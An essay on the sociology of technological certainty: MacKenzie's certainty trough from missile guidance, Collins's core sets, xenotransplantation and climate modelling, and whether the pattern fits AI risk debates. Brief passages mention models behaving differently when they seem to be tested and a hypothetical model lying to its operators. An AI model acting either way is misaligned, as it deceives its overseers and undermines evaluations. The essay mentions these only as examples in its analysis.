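# The certainty trough and confidence about AI risk

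## MacKenzie's finding about missile guidance

The certainty trough is a pattern in how uncertain people are about a technology. Uncertainty is high among those who produce knowledge about the technology by building and testing it, low among those who rely on it or have committed themselves to it without producing that knowledge, and high again among those who feel alienated from the institutions behind it or back a competing technology. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, arrived at the pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, and generalized it in a short chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998).

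The concept comes from science and technology studies, in which sociologists and historians study how scientists and engineers come to treat something as a fact. It matters more widely because most people have to judge technical claims partly by how confident the speaker is. For example, engineers, academics, commentators and members of the public all hold views on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of them are very confident. If people's confidence depends on their position relative to the technical work as well as on what they know, listeners should discount it by different amounts for different speakers.

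### How MacKenzie studied missile accuracy

In Schyfter and MacKenzie's *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (2018), MacKenzie recalls that he trained in applied mathematics and wrote a doctorate on how statistics developed in Britain, tracing the influence of its founders' commitment to eugenics. He turned to missiles in the 1980s. His curriculum vitae at the University of Edinburgh lists two grants from the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, for work on strategic missile guidance between September 1984 and March 1987, and another for work on Soviet guidance in 1988 and 1989. Early in 1987 he also had £2,000 from a British research council for a project called "The Management of Technical Uncertainty", a title that also fits the part of the book relevant here.

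The book follows missile guidance through a succession of American weapons. The air force and the navy began with moderately accurate missiles that could threaten cities, and ended with missiles accurate enough to threaten the other side's missiles in their silos, a use strategists call counterforce. MacKenzie conducted 140 interviews for the book with guidance and navigation technologists, officers of both services, and senior officials such as the former defense secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger.

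A ballistic missile steers only in the first minutes of its flight, while its engines burn, and then coasts. The guidance system therefore has to get speed and direction right by the time the engines stop. Inertial guidance, the kind at the centre of the book, does this without any outside signal. Gyroscopes hold a fixed direction, accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a computer uses these changes to calculate the missile's position. An enemy cannot jam such a system, but nothing outside it corrects its errors, so a slight drift in a gyroscope causes a large miss when the target is several thousand kilometres away. Engineers express accuracy as the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target inside which half of the warheads should fall.

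Students who read MacKenzie at MIT get a guide from MIT OpenCourseWare with questions about how anyone knows that radius and in what ways testing is more than a technical matter. The armed forces fire missiles and measure the misses. But American test missiles flew west from California to the Marshall Islands in peacetime, and missiles in a war with the Soviet Union would have flown north over the Arctic, a route that no American test had covered. Somebody had to decide that the test flights were a good enough guide to wartime flights. That decision may well have been sound, but the people who made it knew more about its weak points than the people who later read the number.

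### The curve and the people on it

MacKenzie summarized his finding in a simple graph. The horizontal axis is distance from the site of production, the place where people make and test the knowledge, which in this case is the guidance laboratory and the test range. The vertical axis is uncertainty. The line starts high near the site of production, drops to a low point in the middle and rises again on the right. Certainty is highest at the bottom of the trough, which confuses people because the name suggests a lack of certainty.

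The producers of the knowledge are on the left. In the missile case, they were the technologists who designed guidance systems and who ran and interpreted the tests. They had doubts about the accuracy figures, though they did not think the missiles were useless. They were unsure how much of a figure came from measurement and how much from assumption, and how well it would hold for a missile that nobody had prepared for a trial.

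Uncertainty was lowest among committed users. They belonged to the missile programmes or depended on them, and they needed an accuracy figure for their work but had no part in producing it. A planner who has to assign warheads to silos wants a radius to put into the calculation, and so does an official who has to defend a budget. These people treated the missiles' accuracy as an established property, much as a driver treats a speedometer reading.

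The best-known figure on the right of the curve is Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), describes him as a long-time sceptic of missiles who made their supposed accuracy an issue in his campaign. He wanted the United States to spend more on bombers as its main deterrent, and he thought the uncertainty about missiles was much greater than their supporters allowed.

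Other people shared Goldwater's doubts about missile accuracy, including some who were not his allies. Yanni Loukissas's *Reading Response* (MIT, 2006) cites a passage in which MacKenzie lists the causes that these doubts served. Some people used them to argue for manned bombers, whose crews can look for the target themselves. Others used them to argue for a more dovish defence policy and for cancelling the MX, a large American missile whose whole purpose depended on precision. The doubts also helped advocates of radio guidance, in which ground stations track the missile and send it corrections, and people who wanted larger warheads, since a bigger explosion makes up for a bigger miss. Hawks and doves could therefore both be at the far end of the curve while agreeing only that the official accuracy figure was too good.

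The list also shows that the people at the far end are either estranged from the institutions behind the missile or committed to something that competes with it. They are not ignorant. Goldwater, for example, was a pilot and a general in the Air Force Reserve, and he knew a lot more about strategic weapons than most voters.

MacKenzie's curve makes no prediction about people who have never thought about missile accuracy. They have not seen the failed tests that give engineers reason to doubt, and they have no bomber to promote, as Goldwater did. Someone who hears the official figure on the news may repeat it as confidently as a planner would, or may not care. A reader can easily misplace such people at the right of the curve, where uncertainty is high, because MacKenzie contrasts the curve with a common expectation that does concern them. One might suppose, he writes, that people closest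 to a technology would trust it most and that people who know nothing of it would fear it. He calls that an oversimplification.

An opinion poll of the general public therefore cannot settle much about the right-hand side of the trough, because most respondents would have no stake in the technology and no quarrel with it. If they were very unsure, the result would look like the far slope but would not be evidence for it, and a very sure public would not be evidence against the curve either. To test the far end, a researcher has to find people with a grievance or a rival commitment and ask how sure they are.

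### Why doubt drops out and comes back

The mechanism behind the curve has several steps, and each of them can fail without the others.

Laboratory and range tests of missile guidance can leave engineers unsure what a result means. If a gyroscope drifts more than it should and the next test goes better after the team adjusts it, the improvement might be due to the adjustment or to luck. If a warhead lands wide, the cause might be the guidance system, the winds on re-entry or the instruments that tracked the flight, and somebody has to decide whether the shot counts.

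Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, calls the general form of this problem the experimenter's regress, which he explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015). A failed replication counts against a finding only if the researchers did it properly. Doing it properly takes skill that nobody can write down in full, so others can always dispute whether the work was good enough. In practice, people settle the dispute by judgement, and those involved remember that they did so and that a colleague disagreed.

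The team then reports a figure to people who did not hear the arguments behind it, and those arguments are not passed on. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Engineers call a component a black box when they use its output without opening it up, and Loukissas's summary of the book describes black boxes as the building blocks of technology. A programme would never finish a missile if every user re-examined every result, so the labour has to be divided, but this also means that people receive results without the doubts about them.

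Missing information would be enough to make users more confident than producers, but users also have motives to be confident. An officer whose command consists of missiles, or an official who has told Congress that they can destroy silos, gains nothing by asking how many judgement calls went into the radius, and the answer would only make the job harder. MacKenzie's middle group has both the ignorance and the motive, and the missile case does not show how much each contributes to their confidence. This matters because the two have different remedies. Telling a planner about the failed tests should make him less sure if the trouble is ignorance, but if it is motive, he will find reasons why those tests do not matter.

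Rivals have the opposite motive. Even a supporter of bombers who has never run a missile test can reasonably ask how anyone knows what a missile will do over the Arctic. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the people at this end as outsiders and competitors who criticise the knowledge on moral, economic or political grounds rather than technical ones. In the missile case, that fits the critics' motives better than their arguments. Goldwater's reasons were political, but in public he argued about accuracy. The reading group's blogger likewise saw the whole episode as one in which people used technical claims to defend policies that rested on values.

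Doubt is high at the two ends of the curve for different reasons, so the same amount of doubt is not equally strong evidence at each end. The engineer doubts because of something he saw, while the rival would have looked for a reason to doubt whatever the tests had shown, which makes his doubt a poor sign that anything is wrong. But someone looking for problems can still find a real one. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* accuses the missile's critics of abusing science, but concedes that those who thought its accuracy overstated, or hard to establish, may have been right in some respects.

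In the same post, the blogger makes a sharper objection, doubting that the horizontal axis measures a single quantity, as MacKenzie draws it. A person's view of missiles depended on his branch of the armed forces, whether he was running for president and how he thought the United States should win the Cold War. The objection matters little for the left half of the curve, because the planner really was further from the tests than the engineer. It matters more for the right half, because Goldwater and the planner differed in what they wanted to be true. Neither had run the tests, and both depended on what others told them. Separate axes for distance and commitment might have been more accurate, though the drawing would have been harder to remember.

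### Collins and the enchantment of distance

Collins had been working on a related idea, which he calls "distance lends enchantment". The bibliography of MacKenzie's 1998 chapter lists a 1987 article by Collins on how television presents science. Collins told Physics Today that the further a person stands from the scientific work, the more "decisively perfect—or wrong" it looks, which is why outsiders can be more certain than insiders. He holds that distance in time has the same effect. Historians who go back to a classic experiment rarely find it as simple and clear as it has come to seem.

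In this scheme, the people closest to the research are what Collins calls the core set, the scientists directly involved in a dispute, who run the competing experiments and attack one another's results. His own long case study, begun in 1972, was of the search for gravitational waves. Members of a core set know how much depends on trusting a particular instrument or colleague, while everyone else gets an account that leaves this out.

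Collins and MacKenzie agree about the left half of the curve, for much the same reason, but disagree about the right half. On MacKenzie's axes, Collins's line for uncertainty would start high, fall as distance grows, and stay low instead of rising again, because in his account the most distant people are the most certain.

Collins and MacKenzie differ partly because they describe different people, so each could be right about his own group. Collins is thinking of anybody who gets science at second hand, and most such people have no stake in the matter, while MacKenzie's far group has a large one.

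The rest of the difference between MacKenzie and Collins comes from what each counts as uncertainty. In an invented example, an engineer, a planner and a supporter of bombers each estimate the probability that a missile will land as close to its target as its makers claim. The engineer says 60 per cent, the planner 95 and the supporter of bombers 5. Their doubt about the missile is the remainder, which is 40 points for the engineer, 5 for the planner and 95 for the supporter of bombers. Doubt therefore starts fairly high, falls and then rises steeply with distance from the laboratory, which is MacKenzie's trough. How sure each person is of his own opinion can be roughly measured by how far his answer lies from an even chance. That gap is 10 points for the engineer and 45 for each of the other two, so certainty rises with distance from the laboratory and stays high, which is Collins's line.

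MacKenzie's wording fits the first measure better, since he begins the 1998 chapter by asking how intimate knowledge of technologies affects confidence in them. Confidence in a technology means trust in it. Goldwater had little trust in missiles, but nothing suggests that he doubted his own opinion of them. Anyone who uses the curve has to choose between the two measures first, because a flat rejection of a technology counts as high uncertainty on the first and high certainty on the second.

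### How much the curve can bear

MacKenzie rightly presents the drawing as schematic. He based it on his own reading of a large body of interviews and documents, not on a line fitted to questionnaire answers from a sample of engineers, planners and bomber enthusiasts. The axes have no units, and he chose how deep the trough is and at what distance it is deepest.

The interviews are a strength, because few people outside the weapons world have talked to so many inside it. They also have limits, some of which MacKenzie has acknowledged. He told Schyfter that the people he spoke to in the nuclear weapons complex faced harsh criminal penalties for breaking security rules and took care not to break them. An engineer in that position may have kept his worst doubts to himself, but he may also have withheld classified test results that would have justified more confidence.

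MacKenzie was trying to open the black box as far as he could, and because he asked interviewees where the judgement calls were, he was likely to hear about them. He also belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British anti-nuclear movement, which might have inclined him to doubt the weapons. But he thinks that interviewing pulls a researcher towards seeing the world as the interviewees do, and the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner attacked the book for failing to condemn the enterprise. It is hard to say which way these influences biased his account overall.

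The evidence for the far end of the curve seems thinner than for the rest. The publisher's description of the 140 interviews lists technologists, officers and officials, but doesn't list opponents of the missile as a separate group. Some of the air force officers may have favored bombers over missiles. Public figures such as Goldwater also left speeches, but campaign speeches are poorly suited to measuring uncertainty because candidates say what helps their campaign.

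In his 1998 chapter, MacKenzie makes the general claim cautiously, writing that several pieces of research "suggest" the more complicated pattern beyond missiles. The works he cites include studies of uncertainty in climate change and his own article on deaths in computer-related accidents. But the chapter is five pages long, and the keywords listed for it in the index EconPapers are mostly about ballistic missiles and inertial guidance, so the claim appears to rest mainly on the missile case. Brown and Michael have since extended the idea from claims about how well a technology works to promises about what it will do in future. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, after fieldwork among climate modellers, disputed that producers are reliably the ones in doubt.

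MacKenzie showed that, in at least one important case, trust in a technology did not rise steadily with closeness to it. The people who produced the accuracy figures doubted them more than the people who used them did, for reasons that would apply to many other technical figures. He did not measure how common or how strong the pattern is.

*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) suggests that MacKenzie's treatment of accuracy and testing may apply to newer technologies, including AI. Provisionally, the engineers who train and evaluate the most capable models would stand at the site of production. Executives, investors, officials and commentators who build on those engineers' results would stand at the middle distance, and people who reject the companies or favour a different kind of AI would stand at the far end. It is harder to say what these groups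 would be certain about, because the missile case involved one claim, that the weapon was accurate, while AI risk involves at least two confident positions, that catastrophe is likely and that the risk is negligible. Each position has committed followers who did not produce the evidence they rely on. No published study appears to have tested the trough on either position, so its transfer to AI is still a hypothesis. A test would need to examine whether the people nearest to the models doubt both positions more than those who argue about them from further off.

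## The view that the trough carries over to AI

If the certainty trough applies to AI, the engineers who train and test the models are less sure where the technology is heading than the people who use it, fund it or write about it. The missile case alone cannot establish this, because MacKenzie's planners were confident about a weapon that already existed and that engineers had tested. People who are confident that AI will or will not end in catastrophe are predicting a future outcome, which no laboratory can measure.

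The missile and AI cases are more alike than they may seem. The missiles' accuracy figure was partly a forecast too, since no test had covered the wartime route. Beliefs about AI's future usually rest on beliefs about present models, such as what they can do and how well their developers can control them, and engineers do measure these things. Anyone who thinks these measurements are more reliable than they are will probably draw conclusions that are too firm, whether hopeful or fearful.

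An engineer's knowledge is less useful, though, for questions that are less about the model. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, followed a humanitarian organization that was building a mapping system with AI. They point out that specialists in a technology typically lack expertise in the fields where others will use it, and tend to underestimate how hard it is to make a promising system work outside controlled conditions. So an engineer might have good reason to doubt a test score but be naively confident about what the model will do in a hospital. The case for the trough is strongest on questions that depend heavily on how models behave, and the risk of catastrophe is at least partly such a question.

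### Pig organs and the scientist's two roles

In their 2003 study of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, Brown and Michael applied the curve to expectations about the future rather than to devices. They interviewed researchers in companies and public laboratories, surgeons and policy officials, held focus groups with members of the public, and read documents going back two decades or more. They asked people what they had once expected of the field, and whether they thought newer fields such as stem cell research would develop the same way.

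Interviewees remembered high hopes in the early 1990s. Researchers had begun giving pigs human genetic markers to prevent hyperacute rejection, in which a patient's immune system attacks a pig organ at once, and one British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent. But preventing hyperacute rejection would still leave other immune barriers, and people also worried that animal diseases might spread to patients.

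The interviewees disagreed about stem cells. One kidney surgeon had worked on the immunology of xenotransplantation and admitted not having foreseen how long it would take. The surgeon still expected stem cell research to progress quite quickly because, unlike a pig kidney, stem cells did not go against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls" and blamed the optimism on the need to raise money. Brown and Michael attribute the disagreement to how close people were to the research. Those who did primary research in biotechnology applied the lesson of xenotransplantation to other fields, while people further away thought the next field would be different.

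The surgeon was cautious about a field whose failures he or she had seen up close, but hopeful about one known mostly from outside. This contrast is especially useful for understanding AI because it shows that distance depends on the particular work as well as the person. An engineer who makes language models run faster may be about as far from the tests for dangerous behaviour as a well-read journalist is, even if the engineer works in the building where the tests are run.

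Brown and Michael also noticed that scientists who were full of doubt in private often made strong public claims for their inventions, which is a difficulty for MacKenzie's curve. They reply that a scientist is both a researcher, who produces knowledge and sees what is wrong with it, and an entrepreneur, who uses that knowledge to attract investment and so joins the confident users in the middle of the curve. Promises can also raise a company's share price long before anyone can check them, and if they fail, the loss usually falls on investors, patients and public bodies.

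This reply is plausible, but if an analyst can reclassify any confident engineer as an entrepreneur, no engineer's confidence can count as evidence against the curve. The roles explain something only if the analyst can assign them in advance, based on whom the scientist is addressing and what the scientist stands to gain. One could then check whether the same AI researcher sounds more certain when talking to investors than when talking to colleagues.

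Confidence in xenotransplantation also changed over time. As the promises failed, users learned about the difficulties researchers already knew, and Brown and Michael drew the trough as narrower, with fewer people in it. According to the regulator, kidney patients' associations had pushed very hard for the technology but rapidly lowered their expectations once they heard about the hurdles. These patients had a strong motive to believe in it, so their change of mind suggests that ignorance explained much of their confidence. But the chair of one patients' organization said patients thought stem cells had overtaken xenotransplantation, so some may have moved their hopes to stem cells instead of becoming more cautious.

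Failure narrowed the trough, and AI has not failed in the same way. Language models now do many things that sceptics thought were far off, so people who believed the companies' promises have had fewer disappointments to learn from than kidney patients did. The trough around AI might therefore still be wide. Alternatively, the users might have been right to be confident and the engineers' doubts excessive.

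The study is small, and Brown and Michael call their material a snapshot. After the disappointment, they asked people to recall what they had expected, and by then it was easy to claim to have learned a lesson. Some of these people had shared the early optimism while they were working on the problem. Laboratory work evidently doesn't produce doubt straight away, and may do so only after several years of failed experiments.

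### What people outside the laboratory miss

AI engineers also see many experiments fail. Training a large model takes weeks or months of computation, and a run can become unstable for reasons that nobody fully identifies. The team may then go back to a saved copy, change some settings and carry on. In evaluations, which test what a finished model can and will do, the score can change with the wording of the question, the number of attempts or the software tools that the model can use. Some test questions may have been in the training data, and a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Somebody has to decide which set-up gives the real result, as somebody at the missile range had to decide which shots counted.

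Most of this disappears before the result reaches the public. In 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand manipulating a Rubik's cube, and The Gradient's *An epidemic of AI misinformation* lists facts that viewers could easily miss. A conventional algorithm from 1992 worked out which faces to turn, and the AI had learned only how to move the hand. The cube contained Bluetooth sensors. At best, the hand solved 20 per cent of fully scrambled cubes. The engineers who ran the trials must have known this, but the press tended to miss it. The Washington Post repeated the researchers' statement that they had not explicitly programmed the machine to solve the puzzle.

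Journalists also hear more from companies than from independent researchers. According to Nieman Lab, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by J. Scott Brennen and his colleagues found that nearly 60 per cent of the British news articles about AI in its sample were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Some of these industry sources may have been engineers, but anyone who announces a product is taking the entrepreneur's role.

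Even an accurate report can mislead because researchers use ordinary words in technical senses. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) gives the examples of "predict", "read" and "learn". The technical use of "learn" goes back to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel about programs that played checkers. These words may well suggest a mind to people outside the field, even though specialists often use them without thinking of one. An investor who hears that a model has learned to read contracts may imagine something closer to a junior lawyer than the engineer meant.

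In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how this kind of confidence spread after the release of ChatGPT. He compared the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and articles in the New York Times between November 2022 and August 2024. He argues that the companies presented language models, which generate plausible text, as if they were sources of knowledge. His definition of hype already includes exaggeration and implausibility, so the study is better evidence of how confident claims circulate than of whether they are wrong.

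Heavy users of AI, such as programmers who work with a language model all day, often see it make mistakes, whereas missile planners never fired a missile in war. Heavy users should therefore be well aware of everyday errors, and the trough may be shallow or absent for those errors. But they rarely see how a model behaves in the unusual situations that developers create to test whether it will deceive people or help with weapons. If heavy users are overconfident, it is more likely to be about rare and extreme behaviour, which also matters most for the risk of catastrophe.

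### What researchers and technology workers report

The largest set of interviews with AI researchers about hype comes from the English professor John Gallagher and his colleagues. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 108 researchers about the difficulties of explaining their work. The University of Notre Dame's summary of the project, *Research project outcomes*, reports that the researchers often had to deal with misconceptions, and that news coverage amplified both inflated expectations and unrealistic fears. Films such as *The Terminator* caused some of the public misunderstanding. The researchers also described pressure to publish quickly, which led to less refined papers with more errors.

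The interviewees' complaints about hype in both directions fit the view that outsiders are overconfident in both directions. People who have watched colleagues rush to meet a conference deadline also have a good reason to be careful with published results. But the interviewees mostly taught and did research at universities, so they were not the people who train the most capable models. More importantly, a researcher can think that others exaggerate without being unsure. One who is certain that AI poses no danger would also call the public's fears unrealistic.

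For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. They said hype could harm their research, because people might expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to get funding. They were describing in themselves the double role that Brown and Michael identified.

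Galanos also applies MacKenzie's curve to AI directly, and no other author appears to have done so. He reproduces the curve in his thesis to justify interviewing developers, whose uncertainties might be revealing when people with an interest in AI but little experience of building it exaggerate their certainty. He warns against taking the curve at face value, because not everyone who works on AI produces new knowledge. He doesn't test it, which would have required putting the same questions to investors, journalists and users, and his thesis is more about promises and funding than catastrophe. His talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* does address catastrophe, but it examines how people came to frame AI as an existential threat, not how sure each group is.

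In *The Majority AI View*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2025) reports that "virtually 100%" of the technology experts he talks to share a moderate opinion. They find language models useful, think the hype around them absurd and want people to treat AI as a normal technology. He says they keep quiet because they fear for their careers, especially after recent layoffs.

Dash's essay reports what people in the industry told him, but he doesn't say how many he talked to or how he came to talk to them. Their near-unanimity probably reveals more about his contacts than about the industry. It is also unclear whether their views are evidence for the trough. The engineers and product managers he describes know language models well, but most of them probably use the models to build other products and do not train them. That would put them at the middle distance, where doubt should be lowest. One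 could answer that they lack the commitment of MacKenzie's users, since Dash complains that companies are forcing AI on everyone. But someone who regards AI as a normal technology may be very sure that it won't cause a catastrophe, so the moderation of Dash's contacts about hype is weak evidence that they are uncertain about the risk.

### Hedged risk reports and public promises

When a frontier laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what its staff tested and found. In 2026, as before, the evaluators who write these reports tend to hedge their judgements about risk. They may write that they found no sign of a dangerous ability under the conditions they tried, or that they cannot rule one out. The company may then add safeguards as a precaution.

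The heads of these companies make much larger claims about the future. Bareis quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that successfully transitioning to a world with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was perhaps the most important project in human history. Tech Policy Press' *How to study the phenomenon of tech hype* quotes a recording in which Elon Musk, whose company trains the Grok models, says AI will probably be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031.

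Both men hedge a little, but Altman's "perhaps" applies only to how important the transition is, and he assumes that it will happen. Bareis and Galanos both cite the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's warning about this way of speaking, in which someone starts with what might happen and then discusses the consequences as if it will.

The contrast between system cards and such statements fits the trough but is weak evidence for it, because evaluators and chief executives answer different questions. Evaluators judge what one model did in certain tests, while chief executives talk about the whole field over several years. A person could consistently doubt that the latest model can help someone build a weapon and be confident that some model will be able to by 2031. MacKenzie's comparison was cleaner because his engineers and planners were talking about the same accuracy figure. A comparable test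 for AI would require asking evaluators and executives for the probability of the same event by the same date.

### How doom and dismissal could have the same cause

The trough would be most useful for understanding views about AI if it explained why some people are certain of catastrophe and others are certain that there is nothing to fear. Suppose that researchers find a model lying to its operators in an invented scenario. They know how many scenarios they tried before it lied, how often it lied and how its behaviour changed when they reworded the instructions. One commentator hears that an AI lied to its makers and concludes that disaster is close, while another hears that the researchers invented the scenario and concludes that the result means nothing. Each commentator keeps only the part of the result that supports a firm conclusion. The researchers cannot easily reach either conclusion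 because they keep both parts in mind.

Confident statements of both kinds are easy to find. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces how famous intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs spread warnings about AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. He calls their knowledge of AI questionable. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, criticize the public pronouncements of influential technology commentators more generally. Bareis found that the same small circle of technology figures tells stories of both apocalypse and salvation.

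Academics can be just as firm. In *Does AI pose an existential risk* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five experts answered that question in short statements. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence, strongly believed that AI poses an existential threat. Aaron Snoswell wrote that such risks "aren't lurking in the code" and would come, if at all, from human decisions. Short statements leave little room to express doubt, though, and editors can cut what doubt there is. The title of Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* amounts to flat dismissal, but the essay concedes that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" and argues only that it is unlikely.

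People who expect AI to kill everyone and people who dismiss the risk both belong at the bottom of the trough only if the curve shows how unsure people are of their own opinions. MacKenzie's curve shows doubt about the technology. On that measure, those who expect doom belong on the far slope with Goldwater, and only those who trust AI to be safe belong at the bottom. Some who dismiss the risk don't trust AI at all, because they think it hardly works. Measuring how unsure people are of their opinions is therefore more useful for AI risk, but the missile case gives less support to a trough drawn that way.

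Selection may also explain much of the certainty among commentators. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, argues that a technological promise becomes more compelling to research funders as it becomes more popular, and he counts both concern and enthusiasm as popularity. A commentator who is sure of either outcome is more likely to get an audience than one who says it is hard to tell. The public would then hear mostly certainty even if the average commentator were as unsure as the average engineer. To separate selection from distance, a researcher would need to ask commentators who are not quoted how certain they are.

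### Whether hedging is a sign of doubt

A sceptic can accept that engineers hedge more than executives but deny that the engineers are less certain. A company has legal reasons not to declare a model harmless in a public document, and "we cannot rule it out" is safe to write whatever the evaluators believe. Scientists also learn to hedge as a professional convention. Shackley and Wynne (1996), in *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy*, found that many climate scientists felt compelled to talk about uncertainty in front of policymakers but did not want to suggest that it seriously threatened the authority of their science. Someone who took their caveats as a measure of their private doubt would have overestimated that doubt.

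This objection makes system cards much weaker evidence. It matters less when people express doubts that could harm them. If Dash is right that technology workers risk their careers by seeming unenthusiastic, the scepticism they express to him in private is unlikely to be mere politeness. The same goes for the specialists who admitted to Galanos that they exaggerate for funding, since the admission makes them look bad. But these people doubted promises. Those who worry about catastrophe, or who think the worry is silly, may face different pressures at work, and a private complaint about hype doesn't show which of these opinions someone holds.

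Researchers also sometimes make the confident claims themselves. Audétat recounts a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered superconductors in the late 1980s. American physicists needed public support for their funding, and the American press told stories of technological dreams, while newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria kept more to the technical details. Felt attributes this difference between countries to funding, and distance from the laboratory would not predict it. In AI, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) treats the research community as a key source of hype, and Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began.

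The entrepreneur's role can account for many of these claims, because researchers who promise a breakthrough often want a grant or an investor. It explains less about researchers who warn of disaster. Bareis's 17 prominent figures include executives and funders, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the research behind today's models and now warn about where it could lead. Warning of catastrophe seems unlikely to attract investment, unless Bareis is right that fear, like hope, helps to sell the technology.

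## The view that producers can be the surest

MacKenzie's engineers doubted the missile figures because they had watched tests go wrong. But people who spend years building something can also come to believe in it, especially when everyone around them is building it too. Uncertainty would then be low among producers too, and the left half of the trough would disappear. This possibility matters for AI because some of the boldest forecasts of 2026 came from people who run the companies that train the models.

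In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modelling, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen concluded that MacKenzie's curve was too simple, and that people who produce knowledge are sometimes worse than its users at seeing its flaws. She had spent time among people who build general circulation models, the computer programs used to project how greenhouse gases will change the climate, and had interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them.

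### Lahsen's three objections to the curve

MacKenzie could separate producers from users because missile planners didn't build gyroscopes. Lahsen found the two hard to tell apart in climate modelling. For example, a scientist who writes the code for clouds may also use the finished model to study droughts. That research requires trusting the rest of the model.

A climate model also has many sites of production. The one that Andrew Gettelman of the National Center for Atmospheric Research works on has about 1.5 million lines of code, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*. *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy* (2014) points out that no single scientist can "own" something so complex, or easily quantify the uncertainty its limitations cause. A cloud specialist knows the weak points of the cloud code firsthand but takes the ocean code on trust.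 Like the kidney surgeon in Brown and Michael's study, the specialist is close to some of the work and far from the rest, which MacKenzie's single horizontal axis cannot show.

Doubts about a model can disappear even among the people who build it. Proske and Melsen interviewed 11 scientists and programmers at a Max Planck institute in Germany who work on a climate model called ICON, and Eos summarized the results in *When is a climate model "good enough"?* (2025). The team tests new code before adding it to the model but usually stops testing it afterwards. They then assume the code is sound until the model behaves strangely or someone finds a bug by chance. The missile engineers' doubts failed to reach the planners in much the same way, but here the people on both sides are producers.

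Lahsen's third objection, that producers can be blind to faults, is the most damaging to the curve. Weather-trained meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research complained to her that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". One said the developers had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter" (quoted in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines*, 2006). Many of these critics wanted a chance to check the models against the weather. Lahsen inferred that people further from a model's development sometimes know of limitations that the modellers are unwilling, and perhaps unable, to face.

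She also heard modellers joke about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data did not support their model. They said the second-best option was to insert the model's output straight into the satellite's data. Lahsen thought the jokes might show that the modellers knew they tended to trust the model too much. One of the blog's readers replied that such jokes acknowledge uncertainty rather than deny it. On either reading, the modellers were aware of the temptation to favour the model over the data.

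The meteorologists' complaint is also ambiguous evidence against MacKenzie. They worked close to the models without building them, and they had more doubts than the builders, which is the opposite of the pattern in the left half of the curve. But people who feel shut out of a project have a grievance against those who run it, and MacKenzie already expected estranged people to have doubts. The example would be clearer evidence against him if the doubters had been content with their place in the project.

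Lahsen limited the claim herself in the comments on *Trusting the Models* (2006), an Inkstain blog post about her study. She said she was uncomfortable when people took her to mean that modellers have an unhealthy belief in their models. She had written that they "do not necessarily have a consistent, 'healthy skepticism'", and she thought the same was true of people who use models and theories in general. She also agreed with another reader that her paper quotes a warning about modellers getting a bad name by publishing whatever they see in the model and seeming to believe it. Fieldwork like hers can show that overconfident producers exist, but not how common they are.

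### Modellers who distrust their models

Other climate scientists describe the opposite effect. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University told The Christian Science Monitor. She thought models were good at simulating observed changes in temperature, but less good at simulating how quickly ice sheets melt. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land*, an anthropologist likewise found that people who work closely with climate models recognize that the models are likely to be wrong.

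Hayhoe was speaking to a newspaper about whether the public could trust climate models, whereas Lahsen heard what people said at work. As with the climate scientists whom Shackley and Wynne studied, Hayhoe's public caveats are a poor measure of her private doubt. Still, she named particular faults, so she had not stopped looking for them.

Someone can also doubt a model and still be certain of the conclusion. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist at NASA, told the same newspaper it was "kind of bonkers" that the models' estimates of long-term warming still ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius after years of improvement. When newer models began to show even more warming, she thought scientists couldn't fully accept the results until they understood the reason. But she was sure that the outcome would not be fine. Compared with a member of the public who has heard one headline figure, Marvel may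 be less certain how much the planet will warm and more certain that the warming will do harm. AI researchers could similarly be unsure what the next model will do but sure that the technology is dangerous, or sure that it isn't.

Sometimes producers have better grounds for confidence than outsiders can see. Climate Audit, a blog critical of mainstream climate science, compared the dream button with an American government report on temperatures in the tropics. In the models, the air high above the tropics warmed faster than the surface, but the observations didn't match. The report favoured the explanation that the observations still contained errors. The blogger thought the scientists were blaming the data to defend the models.

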